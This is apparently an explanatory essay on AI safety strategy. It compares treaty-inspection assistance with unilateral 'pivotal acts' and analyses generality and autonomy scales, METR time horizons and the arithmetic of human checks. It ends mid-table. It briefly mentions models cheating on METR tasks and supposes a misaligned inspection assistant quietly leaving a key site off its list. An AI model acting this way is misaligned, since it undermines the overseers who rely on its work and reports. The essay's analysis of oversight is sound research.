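# How much generality, autonomy and speed strategic AI tasks require

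## Two strategic goals and the demands they make on an AI system

A strategic task is a job that people give an AI system to change how much danger later AI systems pose. The idea is part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. It responds to the worry about *uncontrollable AI*, a system so capable that nobody could correct it or switch it off once it began to act against human interests. Some people in the field want to use early advanced AI to delay uncontrollable AI, while others want to use it to end the danger permanently.

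These aims can lead to very different jobs. One is checking compliance with a treaty on AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for in-person inspectors, hardware on the chips that lets an international council disable them remotely, and declarations by operators of what their chips are doing, all to ensure that nobody uses the chips for forbidden large-scale training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one way to write such a rule, which is to set a compute threshold. A violation becomes possible above this amount of computing, so inspectors must verify everything above it.

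Inspectors would therefore have a lot to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses undeclared clusters of chips, hidden rooms in data centres, infrared satellite images and suppliers' paperwork. Its example of a suspicious case is a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start work today, but physical inspection takes a great deal of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An AI could do part of that labour by comparing the declarations with the satellite images and supplier records and listing suspicious sites. The inspectors would choose which sites to visit, and governments would decide how to respond to a violation.

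An AI instructed to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth would have no treaty giving it access to the projects. It would have to find projects that their owners are hiding, stop them against the owners' will, and keep doing so as new projects start. It is hard to imagine an official approving each step.

### Why anyone would give such work to an AI

AI already speeds up the development of more AI. Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. The end point of that trend would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. If it does, safety research done at human pace will fall behind.

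In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI labour should therefore be used for safety as well. He names three tasks it could help with: developing new levels of capability safely, tracking how much risk a given development carries, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. The treaty inspectors' assistant is an example of the third.

*Buying time* means delaying the arrival of uncontrollable AI so that safety work and institutions can catch up. The phrase has spread from internet forums to industry leaders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for it. They also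 conceded that these tools do not exist yet, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower capability gains now, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. It also reported investor Chamath Palihapitiya's objection that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These statements show a demand for delay but are much weaker evidence that anyone can achieve it. They also show that companies and governments, with better tools, are meant to make the decisions.

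*Ending the risk* means bringing about a lasting state in which nobody can build and release uncontrollable AI. A ten-year halt after which the race resumes counts only as buying time, however drastic the means.

### Pivotal acts

Much of the older writing on ending the risk uses the term *pivotal act* for a single deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, usually by preventing others from building dangerous AI. The best-known example is melting all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend).

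Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" once covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. The page argues for using the term narrowly, because people can claim some remote relevance to humanity's survival for almost any project. Curing cancer does not count, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

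The page uses a card game to illustrate what does count. A dealer works through a deck containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal, and the dealer stops at the first ace of either color. A joker that kept every ace from coming up would matter enormously, as would a card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, but a card that made the dealer 1% slower would not.

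A small delay is therefore not pivotal, and a longer one may not be either. In the 2022 forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon objected to people using the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) by a few years or decades. A reply to the post gave a more exact rule, under which a delay qualifies if it comes with a second plan for turning the added time into a lasting good outcome, or if it can last as long as the work turns out to need.

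Arbital's examples fit that rule. In one, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have centuries to think while only days passed for the rest of the world. This act buys time but does not by itself end the risk. An act is therefore pivotal because of how much it changes the odds, whether it buys time or ends the risk. Arbital also lists, as a borderline case, a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, which is fairly close to a very strict chip treaty.

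Some people reject this framing altogether. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch criticised the plan for one team with a safe AGI to forcibly shut down all the others, arguing that the case for it is flawed and that the plan harms any institution that adopts it. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes instead that many institutions reach the same result together, without any of them carrying out a decisive act. One commenter on Raemon's post similarly argued that nuclear power plants owe most of their safety to layers of modest precautions and little to heroic interventions. The other side replied that AGI is a new kind of event, and that general rules about complex systems are not enough to determine whether it is an exception.

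That disagreement is about whether many partial measures can add up to a lasting exit from danger. It also affects the demands on an AI, because a decisive act by one team needs a system that can do most of the work, while a process spread over many institutions leaves room for people at every stage.

### Four properties that come apart

Four properties describe what a task demands of an AI system. *Competence* is how well the system performs a given task. *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which it is competent. *Autonomy* is how much it does between human decisions, and what it can do alone may differ from what its operators allow it to do alone. *Speed* covers how fast one copy works, how much work many copies do at once, and how soon the situation requires a response.

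Generality, autonomy and speed need not rise together, as familiar software shows. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. An ordinary chatbot can discuss law, cooking and tax, but it does nothing until the user sends another message. A trading algorithm encodes less knowledge of the world than either, but it buys and sells in fractions of a second without anyone approving the orders.

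A *task profile* specifies the levels of competence, generality, autonomy and speed that a task requires. It depends only on the task, so it stays the same even if a firm uses a highly autonomous system for work that needs no autonomy.

### An early scorecard

In 2019 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, made an early attempt to score plans in roughly this way. Dai collected five "success stories", each a scenario in which safety research leads to a good future, and rated them on seven rows. Three of the rows bear directly on task profiles: autonomy, which Dai explained simply as the opposite of human-in-the-loop; the capability advantage that the AI needs over competing systems; and whether the story assumes strong global coordination. (A *human in the loop* is a person who approves each consequential step before the system takes it.)

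| Success story | What happens | Autonomy | Capability advantage needed | Strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | An AI takes over the world and runs it by human values | High | High | No |
| Pivotal Tool | An AI performs one limited pivotal act, then stops and waits | Low | High | No |
| Corrigible Contender | An AI follows its users' short-term wishes and competes with other AIs | Medium | None | No |
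| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | World powers limit AI while safe, modest systems improve life | Low | None | Yes |
| Research Assistant | A leading project uses AI helpers to extend its lead | Low | Low | No |

Dai gave the Pivotal Tool, in the second row, low autonomy, the same rating as the Research Assistant. This is surprising because the Pivotal Tool is the story closest to an AI that stops every dangerous project, and that job would seem to need autonomy more than any other property. The Pivotal Tool also needs a large advantage over its rivals and gets no help from global coordination.

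One explanation is that Dai scored autonomy by whether a human orders each act. The tool waits for further instructions after each act, and how much it does *within* an act does not affect the score. By the definition of autonomy above, a system that works unsupervised for a month on five continents after a single order has a great deal of autonomy, even if it never acts again.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* helps to show how the two ideas came to be confused. It defines a task as a goal that a system can fulfil completely within a limited space, time and amount of effort. Its example is the enchanted broomstick from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, which has orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick maximises expected utility, and gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its eyes might be faulty.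 One more bucket always raises the probability a little, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. The broomstick can stop if it is allowed to settle for any plan π that is good enough, for example one with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95.

But nobody approves the buckets before or after the repair, which limits the effort and adds no supervision. According to a comment on the same page, people who hear "task AI" think of something non-autonomous, but the term is meant to describe an agent that may act on its own and settles for a good enough result.

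Dai's Pivotal Tool could also be an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. People would then carry out the act themselves, using the AI's designs. On this reading, Dai's low score for autonomy is right, but the difficult part would fall to the people, who would need to be numerous, fast and skilled enough to carry out the plan.

Commenters argued about a different row, which scores how far each story relies on "human safety", meaning the good judgement and character of the people in charge. Dai had scored the Pivotal Tool high. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thought it should be low, and imagined careful developers who give one well-chosen command: provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible. Dai's reply, which seems correct, was that careful developers make a human failure less likely but do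 not make the plan less dependent on the developers. Another commenter wanted the Corrigible Contender's score on the same row lowered from high to medium.

Krueger's command is also a good test of the autonomy score. It leaves the AI to work out on its own how to build a shutdown switch that works on every project in the world, including the secret ones. The task looks low in autonomy only because humans control the switch once it is built.

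Dai called two of the seven rows subjective, and the table is best read as one informed person's judgement. It also provides little evidence about delay, because in the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story governments produce the delay by coordinating, and the AI only makes the wait more pleasant. We can't infer from that AI's low autonomy how much autonomy an AI would need to bring about the delay itself.

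### The hypothesis

The contrast between the inspectors' assistant and the AI that stops every project suggests the hypothesis that buying time mainly needs breadth, with humans deciding, while ending the risk needs autonomous action at scale. The Pivotal Tool is the most obvious counterexample, if an oracle and enough people could really end the risk. The hypothesis could also fail if some ways of buying time leave no room for human approval, for instance because an attack or a rival project moves faster than a committee can meet.

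Even if the hypothesis holds, its practical value depends on whether developers can build a system that has the breadth to help inspectors, diplomats and safety researchers but cannot pursue long plans alone. It also depends on which property makes a system dangerous when it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If the danger comes from autonomy, the inspectors' assistant is fairly safe to build. If it comes from competence, keeping people in charge of every visit may not be enough, because a misaligned assistant could leave the one site that matters off the inspection list.

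## Generality: how wide a system's competence must be

An AI assistant for treaty inspectors has to read infrared satellite images, chip declarations and suppliers' invoices. One system might be superb with the images but useless with the invoices, while another is passable at all three. Which is more general depends on how well a system must do a task for it to count, so we have to set that standard before we can measure generality.

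"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a system's generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Performance is how the system compares with people on a given task. Raising the target can only narrow the range, so a chatbot that is general by the standard of an unskilled person can be narrow by the standard of an expert.

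### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The paper sorts systems into a grid, with rows for levels of performance and two columns for generality. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For written English, that means fluent, literate adults.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
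| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

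The examples date from September 2023, and the right-hand column is badly out of date. A system gets a general rating at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things at the Emerging level, so the grid lists them twice, as Emerging AGI and as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks.

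To count as general, a system must also be able to learn new skills. Physical skills add to its generality, but this definition doesn't require them.

The grid's main weakness is that it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since no person can do everything. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

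Researchers have still not settled how to measure generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality an explicit axis, but finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, concludes that existing tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead gives each system one score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A single score is easy to compare, but two systems can reach the same score with quite different strengths, so a high score earned in mathematics doesn't show that a system can do a job that requires contract law.

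### From two columns to five levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that the grid makes every system either narrow or general, when generality comes in degrees. They proposed five levels of generality, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing, and rated four systems on this scale. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a middle column to the grid, "Broad", for diverse tasks across several domains.

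| Level | What the system can do | Systems rated at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

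The objection is a fairer criticism of the grid than of the definition behind it, since a "range of tasks" can be any size. It still matters in practice, because the grid has no column for a system like the inspectors' assistant, which must handle image analysis, accounting and some law. That range is much wider than AlphaGo's but falls far short of all tasks.

The five levels are still coarse. G.3 covers everything from a few domains to nearly half of human cognitive work, and most strategic tasks probably fall somewhere inside it. The result also depends on how domains are divided. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count driving as one bundle of related tasks, although a driver has to see, predict what pedestrians will do and obey traffic law. Their ratings support treating generality and autonomy separately, because Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on generality.

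Neither scale covers the settings a system works in, which can limit it as much as subjects do. The survey in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) relays a warning from robotics that agents trained at one spatial scale fail at another. An agent trained for surgical suturing, at centimetre scale, would fail at urban planning.

### What the task needs and what the system has

A high rating on either scale doesn't guarantee that a system can do a particular job. Suppose a task requires competence of at least r(d) in each domain d it touches, and the system has competence s(d) there. The system is good enough only if s(d) ≥ r(d) in every such domain. A shortfall in one domain can make the system fail at the job, and a rating based on "most tasks" can hide that shortfall. The task doesn't require competence in any other domain, so invoice sorting is still a narrow task when a general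 chatbot does it.

A task can also require broad knowledge even when what the system does is narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gives the example of translation. A translation system takes in text, outputs text and then stops, but deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would help it translate any text well.

Other tasks look technical but require broader competence outside the laboratory. One test of AGI that Morris and colleagues review, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Most of the breadth required comes from having to work in any kitchen. A robot could get by with recipes and good motor control in one familiar kitchen, but in an arbitrary one it must also find the pans, work out a strange stove and cope with missing ingredients.

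David Krueger's command to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects also requires broader competence than its wording suggests. A chip designer could add a circuit that stops the chip on a signal, but someone also has to persuade manufacturers to include the circuit, get the new chips through customs, write laws that oblige data centres to install them, track down the old chips, and anticipate owners who try to remove the circuit. These tasks take knowledge of law, logistics and how people behave when their investment is under threat. AlphaGo's developers had no such problem, because the rules of Go settle in advance which moves are legal.

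People can supply some of the skills an AI system lacks. If diplomats handle the law and a manufacturer handles the logistics, the AI only has to design the circuit. That task is smaller and requires a narrower range of skills, but the rest of the work then proceeds at the pace of the diplomats and the manufacturer.

### Assembling breadth from services

Drexler's translation example is part of a larger proposal, *comprehensive AI services*. Its central claim is that nobody needs to build one system that is good at everything, because a collection of bounded systems can do the same tasks.

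Developers start with a behaviour they want, describe it as a service, and then decide how to implement it. They divide the service along existing boundaries between fields of knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel. Developers can also train separate systems in parallel and test each one before release. The tools for building new systems stay outside the finished products, so a translation service doesn't need to be able to develop AI.

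The collection then needs a way of sending each job to the right system. Drexler suggests representing jobs and services as vectors (long lists of numbers) in one shared space, and training the representation so that a job lands near the services that do it well. One measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between a job q and a service k:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The value is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for an unrelated pair. By 2018, one algorithm for such searches could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

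Each service covers a region of this space, and some jobs will fall in the gaps. Drexler adds services that develop new services to fill them. Filling a gap is slow and expensive the first time, because it requires gathering data and training a system, but afterwards the gap is covered. Drexler argues that a collection of services that can keep extending itself this way amounts to general intelligence, even though no single agent does everything.

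One objection is that something must still coordinate the services, deciding which jobs to set, in what order, and what to do when two services give conflicting advice. Drexler replies that coordination is one more service, and that managing across tasks overlaps only a little with the knowledge inside each task. For example, the manager of a chemical plant doesn't have to be its best chemist. Drexler also points to a translation network in which a managing component sends pieces of sentences to a few of its thousands of small "experts", which had specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

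This answer is convincing for a chemical plant, where engineers know in advance how the parts fit together, but less convincing for the shutdown circuit. The matching step can route a job only after somebody has noticed and described it. Nothing in a chip-design service would reveal the need for a customs lawyer, so the coordinator has to know enough about customs to anticipate the problem. It needs only shallow knowledge of each subject but has to cover all of them, so splitting the work into services reduces the depth it needs much more than the breadth. The translation network also supports Drexler's argument poorly, because its experts were parts of a single system with wide knowledge.

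People could coordinate the services instead. For treaty inspections they probably would, since the inspectors already choose which sites to visit.

### General models in specialist work

By late 2026 a single general model was an ordinary product. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching on the web, analysing scientific data and building websites. In 2019 it was reasonable to expect specialised systems to remain the practical choice. Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean across all human knowledge.

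Protein design is a harder test, because specialised biology models usually do this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins with only reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

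Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, and every target had at least one success. These figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The report compares the 11% success rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

Other results were closer or went the other way. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2 finished slightly behind RFdiffusion. An internal OpenAI model beat it, with 43.7% of designs meeting the criteria against 27.8%, though those designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory. In a second laboratory experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound.

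Breadth of this kind doesn't make a model reliable at every task. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to develop their abilities unevenly, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it can still fail at everyday work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

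Small gaps in competence add up in a broad task. Suppose a job rests on ten simple judgements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the whole job. The chance of success is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. It should be higher where people can check some of the judgements.

Narrow systems therefore still make sense where developers can define a job precisely, have plenty of data for it and need errors to be rare. Finding cooling equipment on the roofs of suspected data centres is probably such a job. The protein experiment suggests how narrow and general systems will work together, with a general model proposing designs and specialised models completing and filtering them. This arrangement is fairly close to Drexler's collection of services, except that it relies on a very broad model for the central task.

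### When narrowness has to be engineered

If breadth comes by default, getting a narrow system takes extra work, either to train a specialised model from scratch or to limit a general one. Otherwise, a system used only to sort invoices will also have some competence in chemistry and persuasion.

Developers can limit what a system knows. Drexler discusses restricting the information that reaches a component, and rewarding compactness in training so that unneeded content drops out. Developers can also limit the system's task instead of its knowledge. A translation system, for example, may know a great deal of chemistry but produces only translated text. Drexler considers broad knowledge harmless in itself when a system applies it to a bounded task, but leaves open how many tasks are like translation. Drexler also says that the same knowledge could create enormous risks if it served an autonomous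 corporation that maximised profit without limits.

Removing knowledge from a system meant for strategic tasks is awkward because developers can easily overlook how broad those tasks are. In the earlier example of the AI company that claims to be running weather simulations, the inspectors' assistant can question the claim only if it knows roughly how much computing a forecast takes, what the company sells and how people disguise a purchase. If a developer removed everything about deception to make the assistant safer, it would also become easier to fool.

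A narrower system is not always safer, because some skills beyond those a task requires reduce risk. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the general skills, and they warn that strong chemical engineering skills without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. How far harmless skills transfer into dangerous ones is a separate problem.

If buying time mainly requires breadth, as hypothesized, then developers already get the main requirement without trying, and the inspectors' assistant is limited mostly by its least reliable skill. But a worldwide shutdown switch needs at least as much breadth as the assistant, and probably more, so breadth alone can't explain why ending the risk would require a different kind of system.

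## Autonomy: how long a system works without a human decision

Buying time and ending the risk both require breadth, so if they call for different kinds of system, those systems must differ in something else. Autonomy is the obvious candidate, but people use the word for three things: what a system can do alone, what its operators allow it to do alone, and how long a task it can finish.

The treaty inspectors' assistant shows how these can differ. It might be able to investigate a suspicious data centre for a month without help, even though its operators insist on approving every satellite image it orders. It could also work unsupervised for a month on twenty thousand supplier invoices without doing any long task, because each invoice takes two minutes.

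### Levels of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rank systems by autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The *principal* is the person or group the system works for.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
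| A.1: Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
| A.2: Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate | Does most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances don't hold |
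| A.5: Full | Does every task alone | Nothing |

Each step up in autonomy saves human effort but makes oversight weaker or less frequent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider full autonomy a desirable goal, except for a robustly aligned system with limited capabilities and a wholly contained influence on the world.

Their definition concerns capacity, but the right-hand column describes an arrangement between a person and a machine. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be rated A.2 as long as the law required a driver ready to take the wheel. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy purely as the capacity to operate without outside guidance, so they would rate the same car highly whatever the law required.

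Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from *efficacy*, a system's power to change its surroundings. Some systems affect the world only through people who interpret their output and act on it. On an efficacy scale from 0 to 5, a system with comprehensive influence of this indirect kind scores 4, as does a system with moderate influence that can handle physical objects itself. An oracle in the role of Wei Dai's Pivotal Tool could change the world a great deal even though it would have no permission to act.

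### Scoring ability and permission apart

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil that uses separate scales for ability and permission. The framework draws on a common practice in human organisations, where an employee may be fully able to do a job but still need approval first.

| Level | What the system can do | What its operators allow | Human role |
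|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Bounded tasks, each started by a person | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommendations only | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Multi-step work under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Work towards a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single actions | "Mind on" |
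| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run whole operations | Decisions under policies that people authorise beforehand | "Mind off" |

Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets the highest level of permission they may grant. They then choose a level at or below that maximum where the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system.

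ExxonMobil gives two of its systems one level less autonomy than they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can work from a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", which is a level 4 ability, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data downstream. The second answers questions for oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete tasks at level 3 but is only allowed to advise.

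The reasons for the two decisions are more useful than the level numbers. People can compare repaired data with an independent record and undo a bad repair. The engineers have no such record for the adviser's answers, and nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Whether people can check an output and undo its effects also matters in treaty inspection. A wrong entry on a list of suspicious sites leads to an unnecessary visit, but a government can't easily withdraw a public accusation that another has broken the treaty.

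Zheng and colleagues also found that a system can rank above each of its components. The components of the drilling system reach only level 3 on their own, but together they break a goal into tasks and carry them out. This complicates Drexler's proposal to build general competence from bounded services, because developers could find each service modest when tested alone and still end up with a highly autonomous system.

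One weakness of the framework is that it never lets a system's permission exceed its ability. A trading algorithm does almost no reasoning, so it would sit at level 1, where a person must start each task, but real trading algorithms place orders all day without anyone's approval. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. The framework is also based on one company's practice, and there is no comparison yet of how often systems fail at different levels of permission.

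The distinction between a system's permissions and its capabilities is sound, and it matters for AI developers too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track lists of what their AI systems have permission to do, as a metric separate from tests of capability. It rates these lists among the most feasible ways to track how automation affects human oversight.

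### The length of task a system can finish

Tests of AI agents mostly measure ability, and the best-known measure is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

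METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time t. If h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so it is always shorter than h, and much shorter when β is small.

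*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at around 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. Both Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026.

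METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

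The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the tests contained few very long tasks. The figures also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Most of the human times in the November tests are estimates.

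The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

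### Why a long horizon is not unsupervised action

According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a "week-long" task may take an agent much less than a week.

Doing many short tasks does not add up to doing a long one. For example, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An assistant with a horizon of a few minutes could therefore sort invoices unsupervised for a year. Tracing a hidden data centre through a chain of shell companies needs a long horizon even if a person approves every step, because each discovery changes what to look for next.

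The usual horizon also requires only a 50% success rate, which few operators would accept from an unsupervised system. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues put the most advanced model's 80% horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes, while Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours.

Unlike most work, METR's standard tasks also come with full instructions and a test of success that a computer can apply. For the November update METR added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, which suggests progress, since every model was clearly below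 the bar a year earlier. But deciding which of forty suspicious sites justifies a politically damaging inspection is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

### What people hand over

Data from real work suggest less autonomy than the benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A manager with these numbers would let the agents monitor training runs alone but have a person closely supervise their work on inference code, even though the same model does both.

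In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared such company data with forecasts that extend METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on the chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison mixes different tasks and scoring methods, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

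People are nevertheless delegating more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, so they couldn't watch every step each agent took.

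These figures describe how much people permit systems to do on their own, but not how well people supervise them. Lassiter and Bent review a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Requiring a person to stay ready to intervene gives little protection if that person doesn't know when to intervene.

### The arithmetic of human checks

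Occasional checks can make long tasks much more reliable. Suppose, as in the earlier example of ten judgements, that errors are independent and a single error spoils the job. If nobody checks the work, a job of n steps, each correct with probability p, succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% reliability, that is about 37%.

Now suppose a person checks the work after every block of k steps, catches every error, and has the system redo any faulty block. A block of ten steps is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so it takes 1/0.904 ≈ 1.106 attempts on average. The job always ends correctly, but it takes about 111 steps on average instead of 100. In general, the expected number of steps is n/pᵏ, and the expected number of checks is n/(k·pᵏ).

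| Steps between checks | Expected steps | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|
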